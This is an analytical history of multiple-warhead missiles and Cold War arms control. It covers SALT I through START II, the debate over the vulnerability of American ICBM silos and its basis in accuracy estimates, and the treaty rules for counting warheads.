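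American submarines offset part of this disadvantage. Poseidon gained nine warheads per tube, as many as the best version of the SS-18, but only because each warhead was small. A warhead count shows how many targets a force can attack, but not which kinds it can destroy. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, thought a lead in such warheads was worth little. According to the Department of Defense history, he told Kissinger in August 1974 that "Poseidon is not a very good weapon", because its warheads lacked the yield and accuracy to destroy silos.

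The Soviet lead came partly from missile size and partly from having 710 more launchers. In 1985 the average American launcher carried 4.7 warheads and the average Soviet launcher 3.9, because many Soviet submarine missiles and 580 Soviet ICBMs still had one each. In 1972 the administration had answered its critics by arguing that American warheads made up for the smaller number of launchers. That argument lost its force as Soviet engineers fitted their missiles with MIRVs.

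### How much the agreement caused

The growth occurred under the agreement, but it might have happened without one. Kieninger writes that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a large buildup. The Department of Defense history similarly concludes that the two SALT agreements made the competition worse, since they set no limit on MIRV technology and expressly permitted modernisation. Gerard Smith's warning about "permitted channels" applies to silos, because a government that cannot dig more of them will put more warheads in each.

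The CIA saw political pressures in the same direction in October 1972. It expected Soviet leaders to want at least to keep pace with the United States, partly because they had a personal stake in showing that the agreements had not weakened their country. They would also want a strong position for the next round of talks and new weapons ready if those talks failed. The agency predicted that the main improvements would be in accuracy, MIRVs and the survivability of missiles. But it also saw pressures for restraint. Brezhnev had identified himself with the agreements and would lose politically if they collapsed.

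There is little evidence that the freeze increased the American buildup. The United States had stopped at 1,054 silos and 656 submarine tubes in 1967, five years before the agreement, and had turned to MIRVs before any treaty limited its launchers. In March 1970, Spiers described a planned force of more than 7,000 reentry vehicles by 1976. The United States had 6,832 on its missiles at the end of that year and passed 7,000 in 1978. If the freeze had diverted extra effort into warheads, the force should have exceeded the earlier plan, but it reached the planned size about two years late.

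The United States also did not use the extra capacity that Kissinger's office had advertised in 1972. It never put MIRVs on the remaining 450 Minuteman IIs, which carried single warheads until they came off alert in 1991. The conditions that Laird and the Joint Chiefs attached to their support helped protect new programmes, such as the Trident submarine. But the first Trident missile, which entered service in 1979, carried up to eight warheads, compared with Poseidon's ten. Its larger warheads improved the quality of the force but did not add to the number of warheads.

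The Soviet decision to build multiple-warhead missiles also came before the agreement. Podvig dates the start of work on the SS-18 to 1969 and on the SS-17 and SS-19 to 1970. The decision followed a dispute among Soviet military, industrial and political leaders so bitter that people called it the "small civil war". The leaders chose to put multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos, where they could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, rather than keep the vulnerable missiles of the 1960s, which were useful mainly for striking first. The agreement, signed in 1972, cannot have caused that choice, although the talks had begun by the time the leaders made it and Soviet planners may have expected some limit on silos.

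It is harder to say whether the freeze affected how many of these missiles the Soviet Union built. By Norris and Cochran's count, the Soviet missile force had 6,003 warheads at the end of 1979, well above the 4,600 that Spiers had projected for a world without limits. This is weak evidence that the freeze increased the number of warheads, because some forecasts were too low and others too high. In *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Lambeth (1975) thought the Soviet Union might eventually have as many as 7,800 reentry vehicles within the limits discussed at Vladivostok. Podvig cites intelligence projections of up to 14,000 warheads on ICBMs alone by the mid-1980s, more than twice the number that Norris and Cochran count.

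Without the freeze, the Soviet Union could have dug new silos and put MIRVed missiles in them too. Between 1969 and 1972 it had started roughly 100 silos a year. Five more years at that rate would have added 500, enough for 3,000 warheads if each held an SS-19. The CIA believed the big construction programmes had already ended, which makes so large an addition unlikely. Still, the freeze is more likely to have lowered the Soviet warhead total slightly than to have raised it.

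The judgement changes if SALT I is compared with an agreement banning MIRVs instead of with no agreement. The missile launchers of 1985 carried 17,162 warheads, but would have carried 4,046 with one warhead each. The freeze did not produce the additional warheads, about 13,000 in all, but a MIRV ban might have prevented them if Moscow and Washington had been willing to sign one.

### What the ABM Treaty removed

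The ABM Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed the same day, did the most to weaken the case for MIRVs. It kept missile defences so small that American missiles no longer needed MIRVs to get past them. In 1970, when the Soviet Union had only 64 ABM launchers around Moscow, Spiers had estimated that without limits it could have up to 2,100 by the end of the decade. If each fired one interceptor and every interceptor worked, they could stop all 1,710 American missiles if each missile carried a single warhead. The treaty allowed 200 launchers. Even a perfect defence of that size would let 1,510 missiles through, before allowing for those lost to a first strike. In 1974 the two governments cut the limit to 100.

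The United States nevertheless added 3,236 missile warheads between the end of 1972 and the end of 1978. Garthoff observes in the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* that the treaty failed to slow the deployment of offensive missiles, especially because nothing constrained MIRVs. American planners could still argue for keeping some MIRVs in service as a hedge against improved anti-aircraft missiles or a sudden Soviet withdrawal from the treaty, but that hedge hardly required completing a programme designed before the treaty existed. MIRVs also served to cover more targets, a purpose the treaty did not affect.

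Soviet planners had even less need to penetrate defences, because the United States completed only one ABM site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1975 as too expensive. By Norris and Cochran's count, the Soviet Union still went from about 70 ICBMs with MIRVs at the end of 1975 to 818 ten years later.

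## The feared first strike against American silos

The Soviet Union had about three ICBM warheads for every two American silos at the end of 1974, and six for every silo ten years later. The 1972 freeze ruled out one possible remedy, digging more silos to give the attacker more targets. For about a decade, American officials and analysts argued over whether the Soviet Union could destroy nearly all the silos in one attack, and whether it could gain anything by doing so.

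### Why multiple warheads reward the side that shoots first

An attacker who wants to be fairly sure of destroying a silo sends two warheads, in case one fails or misses. Two for each of the 1,054 American silos makes 2,108 warheads. With one warhead per missile, the attack takes 2,108 missiles, more than the 1,618 ICBM launchers that American officials credited to the Soviet Union in 1972. With ten, it takes 211. The Soviet Union had 308 silos for its ten-warhead SS-18 alone, so it could have made the attack with about two-thirds of them and kept all its other ICBMs in reserve.

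The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), a background paper for the Senate Budget Committee, calls an attack with single-warhead missiles a "self-disarming act" when the two forces are about equal. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a two-thirds chance of destroying its target. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys 667 and has none left, while the other side still has 333.

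With ten warheads per missile, the same attacker fires 200 missiles and sends two warheads to each silo. The chance that both fail is one in nine, so the attack destroys about 889 silos. The attacker still has 800 missiles with 8,000 warheads, while the other side has about 111 missiles with 1,110 warheads. In both cases the two sides were equal before the attack, so comparing their totals would not have shown this difference in outcome.

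MIRVs also make each silo a more valuable target, because destroying one missile now removes several warheads. Both governments can see this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire early, even if it does not want a war, because the side that waits may lose most of its land-based missiles. Krepon writes in his Arms Control Wonk retrospective that the added retaliatory power from MIRVs was little comfort, since the power to strike first grew as well.

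### The chance of destroying a silo

In the example, the two-thirds chance was an assumption. A real estimate depends mainly on the accuracy of the missile, which analysts express as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. It also depends on the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. The standard formula for a warhead that works is:

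Chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, a warhead has a one-half chance of destroying the silo, because half of all warheads land within the CEP. If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, about 6 percent of warheads (0.5 to the fourth power) land too far away to destroy it. The formula assumes that misses scatter evenly around the target, with no consistent bias to one side.

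The Congressional Budget Office considered a one-megaton warhead and a silo built to withstand a blast pressure of 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about 140 times normal air pressure. Its results imply a lethal radius of about 332 metres. With a CEP of 366 metres, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP is 0.907 and its square is 0.823, which gives the warhead a 43 percent chance of destroying the silo.

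That 43 percent figure has to be reduced for reliability. US Strategic Command, as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, defines reliability as the probability that a warhead detonates at its assigned target under given conditions, excluding enemy action. The Congressional Budget Office assumed 75 percent reliability for the new Soviet missiles, which lowers the figure to 33 percent. A second warhead raises the chance to 55 percent (1 − 0.67²) if the two act independently. They may not, because the explosion of the first can destroy the second, an effect called fratricide. If only one can explode at each silo, the second is useful only when the first has failed to explode.

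| CEP | One warhead that works | One warhead, 75% reliable | Two, acting independently | Two, but only one can explode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 metres | 43% | 33% | 55% | 41% |
| 183 metres | 90% | 67% | 89% | 84% |

Accuracy matters much more than yield. The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so halving the CEP has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Dividing a large payload into smaller warheads therefore did not have to weaken an attack on silos, provided guidance improved. The debate also came to depend on accuracy, which American intelligence had found the hardest quantity to measure in 1969.

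### Schlesinger, Nitze and the "window of vulnerability"

Schlesinger was concerned about limited nuclear war before he became Secretary of Defense. In a 1968 talk quoted in the Department of Defense history, he compared carrying out the full American war plan to playing Russian roulette with all six chambers loaded, and a limited attack to playing with three, which was hardly attractive but better. Minuteman was the force best suited to limited attacks because it was the most accurate and the quickest to respond. If a Soviet strike destroyed it, the president could attack Soviet cities, but the remaining Soviet missiles could then destroy American cities. Schlesinger thought a country able to put its opponent in this position might extract concessions "without triggering the final holocaust".

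Schlesinger saw the main danger in the throw-weight of Soviet missiles, and wanted the next treaty to make throw-weight roughly equal on both sides. Kissinger and his staff preferred to bargain over launchers and missiles with MIRVs, which Schlesinger thought failed to address the cause of the problem. Other Pentagon officials argued that accuracy mattered most, since accurate guidance would remove the need for large warheads and eventually for large missiles.

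The armed services were less worried in 1972. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a first strike on Minuteman "extremely difficult, if not impossible", given the reliability and accuracy of the SS-9, and the Air Force thought the danger was grossly exaggerated. Analysts on the National Security Council staff said planners had relied on extreme forecasts of Soviet progress. They argued that American submarines would keep the balance stable even if Minuteman became vulnerable.

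The Vladivostok agreement of 1974 spread the fear to more people because it did not limit the number or accuracy of warheads. In 1975 Firmage and Henry calculated in *Vladivostok and Beyond* that the Soviet Union could replace 1,410 land-based warheads with 6,700 or more, enough for a "credible first-strike threat". They supported arms control and proposed limiting missile tests and eventually eliminating land-based missiles on both sides.

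Paul Nitze, who had left the SALT delegation, judged the danger by what each side would have left after an attack. Podvig traces the argument to two articles Nitze published in 1976, in which he measured each side's "residual potential", the combined throw-weight of the launchers left after an initial strike. If the Soviet Union could destroy most of Minuteman with part of its force, its lead in throw-weight would be larger after the strike than before. A president facing that lead might decide not to retaliate, and Soviet leaders who expected this might press harder in a crisis without firing anything. Jan Lodal, a former member of Kissinger's staff, disputed the measure in print, but the intelligence agencies adopted it at about that time and used it until 1981.

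Also in 1976, the government invited outside critics, known as Team B, to reassess the intelligence on Soviet forces. They included Nitze and William Van Cleave, the Pentagon adviser who had opposed the Interim Agreement. Podvig reports that the panel argued that the official estimate of Soviet accuracy was too low, and that its conclusions influenced later estimates. According to one of these, the Soviet Union aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

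By the end of the 1970s, a common claim was that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. New American missiles would not be ready until the middle or late 1980s, and people who feared the years before then called them the "window of vulnerability". Opponents of the next arms treaty, SALT II, cited the danger to Minuteman missiles as a reason to reject it. *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1981) summarised Kissinger's warning about the period ahead as "five to seven perilous years". The same article called the idea of the window exclusively Western, since no Soviet authority could be cited to support it.

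### Timing, fratricide and uncertainty

In a 1976 article, *Strategic Vulnerability*, John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin had questioned the calculations. They pointed to timing, fratricide and the uncertainty a Soviet planner would face, all of which the simple formula omits. The Congressional Budget Office worked through the same problems two years later.

A warhead that explodes on the ground throws up debris that can destroy the next one to arrive. An attacker who wants two explosions at a silo must therefore detonate the first warhead several hundred feet above it and bring in the second with split-second timing. Even then, heat and dust might destroy the second warhead. The dust could take an hour or more to clear, and in that time the defender could launch every surviving missile.

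The office estimated the results of this gamble for missiles with a CEP of 366 metres. If both warheads were set to explode on the ground and the second served only as a replacement for a failed first, the attack would destroy 54 percent of American ICBMs. Trying for two explosions would add eight percentage points if it succeeded and subtract ten if fratricide prevented the second. The 1963 test ban ruled out the experiments that could have shown which would happen.

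The ban also prevented either side from testing its silos against a real nuclear blast. Accuracy in war was also uncertain, because American test missiles flew west across the Pacific to Kwajalein, while wartime missiles would fly north across the Arctic, where small differences in the Earth's gravity could push them off course. Soviet planners presumably faced the same difficulty. Such an error might push many warheads in the same direction, so sending a second one to each target would not necessarily correct it.

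The technical report *Probability Distributions for Weapon System Effectiveness* later dealt with such doubts by treating the lethal radius and the CEP as random variables, which gives a range of survival probabilities instead of a single figure. The Congressional Budget Office used repeated computer simulations for the same purpose. It assumed an attack by 264 SS-18s with eight 1.5-megaton warheads each, just enough to aim two at each silo.

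| Soviet CEP | American ICBMs expected to survive | Range that held 90 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 457 metres | 60% | 45–70% |
| 366 metres | 45% | 30–60% |
| 183 metres | Under 10% | 5–25% |

The office thought the Soviet missiles then entering service would achieve the accuracy in the first or second row. Its best guess was that a strike with them would leave at least several hundred American ICBMs. The third row represented a new generation of Soviet missiles that might be ready in the mid- or late 1980s. A planner with those missiles could hope to leave fewer than 100 ICBMs but had to allow for a one in twenty chance that 250 or more would survive.

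Even a perfect attack on the silos would have missed most of the American arsenal. By the office's count, ICBMs carried 2,154 of 9,854 strategic warheads, or 22 percent. Submarines carried about half, and those at sea were safe from attack. Only about 30 percent of the B-52 bombers stood on alert in normal times, but their crews needed just three to six minutes to take off. Missiles from Soviet submarines would take ten to fifteen minutes to reach the bomber bases. A faster, lower flight path could cut this to about seven minutes, but there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had tested one. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy without ICBMs.

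Schlesinger and Nitze did not deny that these forces would survive, but they questioned whether a president would use them. Calculations of silo damage could not settle that question. Their argument, however, required a Soviet leader to risk his country's survival on American restraint after an attack that, by the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, would have killed millions of Americans. The president could also have responded without attacking cities, because the surviving weapons could hit Soviet conventional forces and isolated economic targets.

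### The MX missile and its hiding places

The United States responded with the MX, a new ICBM with ten accurate warheads. It was meant to survive a Soviet attack and then destroy the missiles the Soviet Union had kept in reserve. One plan in 1978 was to move 300 MX missiles at random through covered trenches, each ten to twelve miles long. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the investment at about $23 billion for 3,600 miles of trench.

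In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 above-ground shelters in Nevada and Utah, moving them so that Soviet planners could not tell which shelters were empty. An attacker would have to use at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of destroying all the missiles, which would carry 2,000 warheads in total. MIRVs had made it possible to destroy several warheads with one, but the shelters would have forced an attacker to use more warheads than it destroyed.

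Shelters could protect American missiles only if the number of Soviet warheads stayed within bounds. Congressional Budget Office (1979) examined how the Soviet Union might respond to such a system and what it would cost the United States over the long term. Podvig found that Soviet designers had considered a version of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads. At that number, 308 missiles would have carried 11,704 warheads, more than two for every shelter. The Interim Agreement had not limited warheads, but the 1979 treaty prohibited such an increase. Podvig thinks, however, that the designers may have dropped the idea because it was impractical.

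Hidden missiles, like mobile ones before them, would also be hard to count. Supporters of the plan suggested counting them at "choke points", such as tunnel entrances, through which every missile would have to pass.

President Reagan cancelled the shelters in 1981. The next year he proposed packing 100 silos so closely together in Wyoming that the first attacking warheads to explode would destroy many of the others. Congress would not pay for missile production under that plan, and in January 1983 Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser, to find a solution.

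The Scowcroft Commission reported in April 1983 that the Soviet Union could not realistically disarm the United States. Its argument rested partly on the different flight times of Soviet missiles. ICBMs needed about half an hour to reach the American silos, while submarine missiles could reach the bomber bases in half that time or less. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, explosions at the bases would give the president time to launch the Minuteman missiles before the ICBMs arrived. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that both arrived together, the bombers would already have taken off. Nitze's scenario did not require the destruction of the bombers, but the commission's argument made it harder to assess the silos' vulnerability separately from that of the bombers.

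The commission then recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and developing a small ICBM with a single warhead. Congress eventually allowed 50 in silos, and the Air Force had them in place by the end of 1988. The search for a less vulnerable missile had ended with more warheads in the same silos. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office had warned that an MX in a silo would give Soviet leaders a strong reason to attack it first. Two Soviet warheads could threaten three American warheads in a Minuteman III silo, or ten in an MX silo.

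### What the Soviet records show

The papers of Vitalii Kataev allowed Podvig to compare the American estimates of accuracy with the Soviet Union's own figures.

| Soviet missiles | CEP, American estimates at the time | CEP, Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 with MIRVs, from 1974–75 | 470 metres, later about 400 | 650–700 metres |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |

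The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and it first deployed them in 1987 and 1988. Podvig derived his figures from the maximum errors that Soviet engineers recorded in test flights. Some of those flights covered only 6,300 kilometres, while a wartime flight would have covered 8,000 to 9,000, but errors usually grow with distance, so this difference probably does not weaken his case.

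The improved SS-18 carried ten half-megaton warheads. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, each would have a lethal radius of about 264 metres against a silo hardened to 2,000 psi. By 1982 the Soviet Union had 226 of these missiles, enough to send two warheads to each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. With the 85 percent reliability that Podvig assumes and no fratricide, the formula gives two warheads a 79 percent chance of destroying a silo at the mistaken CEP of 220 metres, but only 44 percent at the recorded CEP of 370 metres. About 560 Minutemen would therefore survive the attack, instead of about 215.

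The higher result is close to that of American intelligence, which estimated in 1981 that a well-executed attack would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos at that time and about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. In Podvig's own calculation, which assumes somewhat weaker silos, the Soviet force barely reaches the capability in 1991 that the agencies believed it had in 1981. He notes, citing Steinbruner and Garwin, that simple models tend to understate what the attacker could do, so his may too. But his model reproduces the official projections when he enters the official assumptions, so the assumed accuracy and yield explain most of the difference.

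American analysts also overestimated how well Soviet silos were protected, and Nitze's comparison of remaining forces depended on that protection. Later estimates put the silos' hardness at 5,000 psi, and in some cases at 15,000 to 25,000 psi. The Soviet papers give a maximum of 1,500 psi, and in 1979 about 40 percent of the silos could withstand no more than 150 psi. In 1978 the agencies projected that ten years later no more than about 17 of the 1,000 Minutemen would survive a Soviet first strike, while about 670 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American one.

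Podvig concludes that the window of vulnerability "did not exist". His evidence for the early 1980s is strong, although American officials could not have seen it at the time. In 1985 they raised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP, one of the most important figures, from about 220 metres to about 390, close to the Soviet value. By then Congress had begun to pay for the MX.

### How the threat looked from Moscow

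Soviet planners had more reason than American ones to worry about their silos. ICBMs carried roughly two-thirds of Soviet strategic warheads in the mid-1980s. Podvig estimates that in 1979 only about 300 of 1,398 Soviet ICBMs would have been available to retaliate after an American first strike, and that the number then fell as more accurate American missiles entered service.

Schlesinger told President Ford that the small warheads on Minuteman were meant to show Moscow that the United States did not threaten its silos. The signal was weak because the Air Force was preparing a new Minuteman warhead with twice the yield and better accuracy. The Congressional Budget Office thought the Minuteman force could already destroy 40 to 60 percent of Soviet ICBMs in a first strike, and that MX could raise this to over 90 percent. Moscow could not easily tell whether a weapon was designed to strike first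 or to hit reserve missiles after a Soviet attack.

Leitenberg (2026) lists reliability, accuracy, fratricide and timing among the constraints on American counterforce, and the same obstacles would have troubled Soviet planners. But Soviet officers, like their American counterparts, prepared for the attack that seemed technically possible. Former Soviet officials told interviewers after the Cold War that the high command had studied satellite photographs of the American missile fields, where the silos looked poorly protected and stood close together. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* recounts that the officers took this weakness, which Americans feared Moscow would exploit, as a sign that the missiles must be intended for a first strike.

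According to South Asian Voices' *Review of "The Impact of MIRVs and Counterforce Targeting"*, the Russian specialists Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that the United States pursued MIRVs in response to the early Soviet ABM programme, which pressured the Soviet Union to build MIRVs of its own. The reviewer objects that they give too little weight to political choices. Podvig also emphasises decisions inside the Soviet Union, where the leadership chose three separate MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and save money on silos.

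The Soviet missile programmes of the 1970s fit a fear of American attack better than a plan for a Soviet first strike. Engineers hardened missiles and electronics against radiation, and designed the new ICBMs so that crews could launch them two and a half to three minutes after an attack on their silos. They kept working on mobile missiles despite repeated failures. Hardening could also have helped Soviet missiles survive retaliation after a first strike, but in 1980 the Soviets shelved a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate, which is hard to explain if destroying American silos was the main aim.

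Each government called its own proposals stabilising. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of the negotiations behind the 1991 START I treaty, argues that the two sides used competing visions of strategic stability to advance their own aims. Schlesinger's emphasis on throw-weight was an early example. Equal throw-weight would have protected Minuteman, but it would have required the Soviet Union to give up much of the force it relied on most, while leaving American submarines almost untouched.

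The American fear was nevertheless partly sound, regardless of how accurate Soviet missiles were in any particular year. A silo cannot move, and guidance was improving on both sides, so a fixed missile with many warheads would eventually become both vulnerable and worth attacking. The claim that this had happened by the early 1980s rested on wrong estimates, and those who argued that it would paralyse a president ignored most of the weapons he would have left. In *Science & Global Security*, Hobson compared ways to base ICBMs and found that replacing multiple warheads with single ones in the existing silos could quickly improve stability, a change that would have left the number of launchers the same.

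## From SALT II to New START: rules for counting warheads

To limit warheads, negotiators needed a way to count how many each missile carried. They could assume the same number for every missile of a given type, based on flight tests that both sides could watch, or they could get permission to open missiles and look. SALT II used assumed numbers for each type in 1979. START I added inspectors in 1991, and New START replaced the assumed numbers with actual ones in 2010.

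### The search for a MIRV limit, 1973 to 1974

By the spring of 1973 the Soviet Union was close to testing MIRVs, and every agency in the National Security Council was ready to give up some American freedom of action to limit them. Kissinger gave Nixon three options. A total freeze would have held the United States at 350 Minuteman IIIs and 416 Poseidons, and the Soviet Union at no MIRVs at all. Kissinger expected Moscow to respond with an equally one-sided demand that the Americans dismantle their MIRVs. A ban on MIRVs for heavy missiles alone would have left the Soviet Union free to put them on 1,100 light ICBMs. Nixon chose the third option, a freeze on land-based MIRVs that would have exempted submarines and the planned Trident missile, but Brezhnev refused it.

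The Pentagon had suggested letting each side put MIRVs on 550 light ICBMs. Satellites could not show which silos held the new missiles, so Kissinger warned in his memorandum that Washington would have to assume all 1,100 Soviet missiles carried MIRVs.

Soviet MIRV tests began that summer, ending any prospect of keeping the Soviet Union without MIRVs. In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), which reproduces an official history and the text of SALT II, each side could have a total of 2,400 ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs.

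The MIRV ceiling did little to restrain American plans. The United States already planned to have 550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidons, or 1,046 missiles with MIRVs. That left room for 274 more, enough to fill eleven Trident submarines with 24 tubes each.

### How the type rule worked

A year after Vladivostok, American notes on a draft treaty still listed MIRV verification as unresolved, though probably negotiable (*SALT Two Joint Draft Text*, Ford Library, 1975). Negotiators eventually solved the problem by counting missiles and launchers by type instead of trying to identify individual missiles with MIRVs.

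SALT II, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, applied this idea to both missiles and launchers. If a country had flight-tested any missile of a type with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if others had been tested with only one. If a launcher had ever contained or launched a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted against the ceiling, except those used for tests and training. An analyst who identified an SS-18 silo could therefore count it as MIRVed without knowing how many warheads its missile carried. The 30 SS-18s that carried a single large warhead in 1985 also counted as MIRVed.

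The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each missile. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979. The limits were four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The Minuteman III had flown with seven, so the United States promised separately not to go above the three it actually carried. Any submarine missile could carry up to 14, the highest number either side had tested, even though the Soviet SS-N-18 had flown with only seven.

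Each side could monitor these caps during flight tests. Milburn and Watman of Ohio State University explain in *SALT II: Verification* (1979) that radars can detect the number of warheads directly and that analysts can also infer it from the movements of the bus. The treaty therefore limited release manoeuvres as well as reentry vehicles. A bus that made the manoeuvres for releasing eleven warheads would have broken a limit of ten, even if it released fewer. The treaty allowed both sides to encrypt telemetry unless this impeded verification, a distinction that later led the United States to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating.

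President Carter saw another way around a rule based on flight tests. In September 1977 he told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that a country could test a new rocket and then install MIRVs already proven on another missile. Gromyko had thought American instruments could tell MIRV tests from others, and he asked since when the United States was a technically underdeveloped country, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

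The final treaty narrowed this gap by allowing each side only one new type of ICBM. It also required that the reentry vehicle on existing single-warhead ICBMs with a device for aiming the warhead after boost weigh at least half as much as the missile's throw-weight. This rule prevented engineers from testing a small warhead on a large missile and keeping the spare capacity for more warheads. The treaty also settled the old argument about silo dimensions by limiting growth in volume to 32 percent, whether through greater depth, greater diameter or both.

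The Congressional Research Service (1982) regarded these counting rules as part of a shift from purely numerical limits towards some limits on quality. Both governments could now verify a limit on MIRVed missiles with the satellites and radars they had in 1972, because they had agreed to accept an overcount.

### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The rule was hard to apply at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine. They had 180 launchers of the type that American analysts associated with the six-warhead SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others the older single-warhead SS-11, but there was no hard evidence of how many held each.

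In the autumn of 1976 Soviet negotiators agreed to count every launcher for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 as MIRVed, but wanted to treat two missile fields as a special case. They said the 180 launchers there held more single-warhead missiles than MIRVed ones. Fred Iklé, Gerard Smith's successor at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported this to Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*. He was encouraged, because it was the first sign that only those two fields held a mixture.

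If every silo held an SS-19, the two fields had 1,080 warheads. If the Soviet statement was true, at most 89 silos held SS-19s, and the total was no more than 625. An exemption would have required the United States to trust the Soviet statement. It would also have let crews later replace SS-11s with SS-19s, concealed by the closed silo doors, without changing the treaty count.

Gromyko settled the matter at the September 1977 meeting by telling Carter that all launchers at both fields would count towards a new ceiling of 820 MIRVed ICBMs. He still considered the American question "artificially contrived", because he thought satellites could see the features that distinguished silos for MIRVed missiles. He called the decision painful and linked it to Carter's statement that there would be no separate limit on putting MIRVs on heavy missiles. By the Soviet account of what the silos held, the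 concession meant that single-warhead missiles took up more than 90 of the 820 places.

The treaty named both fields and counted all their launchers as MIRVed, so the two governments never had to agree on which missiles were inside. It also required any launcher built or converted after it took effect to have visible features showing whether it was for MIRVed missiles. Counting the SS-11s as MIRVed gave the Soviet Union a reason to replace them with SS-19s, since they already counted toward the ceiling.

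### A MIRV ceiling without a warhead total

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It lowered the limit on missiles and bombers agreed at Vladivostok from 2,400 to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It allowed a combined total of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, of which no more than 1,200 could be missiles.

SALT II set no limit on total warheads. Each side could build one new type of light ICBM with up to ten warheads, so a force of 820 MIRVed ICBMs could have carried 8,200. The Soviet Union had about 5,000 warheads on its ICBMs at the end of 1980. The treaty ruled out extreme loads, such as 38 warheads on an SS-18, but allowed the buildup already in progress to continue.

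The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to delay in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments said they would comply as long as the other did. President Reagan continued this policy until May 1986, when he cited Soviet violations and announced that the SALT limits would no longer determine American forces. At the end of 1984 the Soviet Union had 818 silos for MIRVed ICBMs, two below the treaty's ceiling. The treaty may have kept the Soviet Union from building more, or the ceiling may have matched what it already planned to build.

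### START I: attributed warheads and inspectors

Inspections became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. His government accepted inspections of military exercises in 1986. The next year he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors then began visiting missile bases and factories in both countries. American officials in 1969 had expected Moscow to refuse such visits.

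President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) on 31 July 1991. The State Department's *START Treaty* gives the main limits as 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which ballistic missiles could carry 4,900. Measured against Norris and Cochran's count for 1985, the 4,900 limit required cuts of 38 percent in American missile warheads and 47 percent in Soviet ones. The Soviet Union also had to halve its heavy ICBMs to 154. The treaty text published by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation, also limits each side's total throw-weight, the quantity Schlesinger had wanted to restrict in the 1970s, to 3,600 metric tons.

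Under START I, the two governments counted warheads by attribution, assigning a fixed number to each missile type and multiplying it by the number of missiles deployed. An SS-18 or MX counted as ten warheads, a Trident II as eight, an SS-19 as six and a Minuteman III as three. Even after the Soviet Union halved its SS-18 force to 154 missiles, they counted as 1,540 of the 4,900 missile warheads allowed. A government could therefore no longer add warheads at will while keeping the same number of launchers.

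To check this, the two sides exchanged detailed data on their forces and notified each other of changes. They agreed not to encrypt telemetry, with narrow exceptions, and gave each other recordings of it after flight tests. Inspectors also watched the gates of a factory at Votkinsk that made Soviet mobile missiles, which addressed one of the hardest problems of 1969.

Up to ten times a year, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and check that it carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it. The host crew opened the front of the missile but could cover the reentry vehicles to reduce the risk that inspectors would learn secrets about the warheads' design. One missile with too many warheads would prove a violation, but a correct count at one base was weak evidence about the rest of the force.

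Attribution became less reliable when a country removed warheads from its missiles and wanted the treaty count to fall accordingly, because it could later put them back, a step known as uploading. START I therefore let each side lower its attributed total in this way by no more than 1,250. A side could keep the platform that held the warheads if it removed one or two from each missile of a type, but if it removed more, it had to destroy the platform and install a smaller one.

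START I did not limit warheads in storage or require either side to destroy the ones it removed. It also undercounted bomber weapons, since a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead no matter how many bombs it could carry. The treaty took effect in December 1994, after the Soviet Union broke up and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons on their territory.

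### START II and the ban on land-based MIRVs

On 3 January 1993 Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, signed START II, which would have banned all ICBMs with more than one warhead. Each country would have cut its strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500, with no more than 1,750 on submarine missiles. Russia would have eliminated its SS-18s but could have kept up to 105 SS-19s with one warhead each. The United States would have given up the MX and left one warhead on each Minuteman III.

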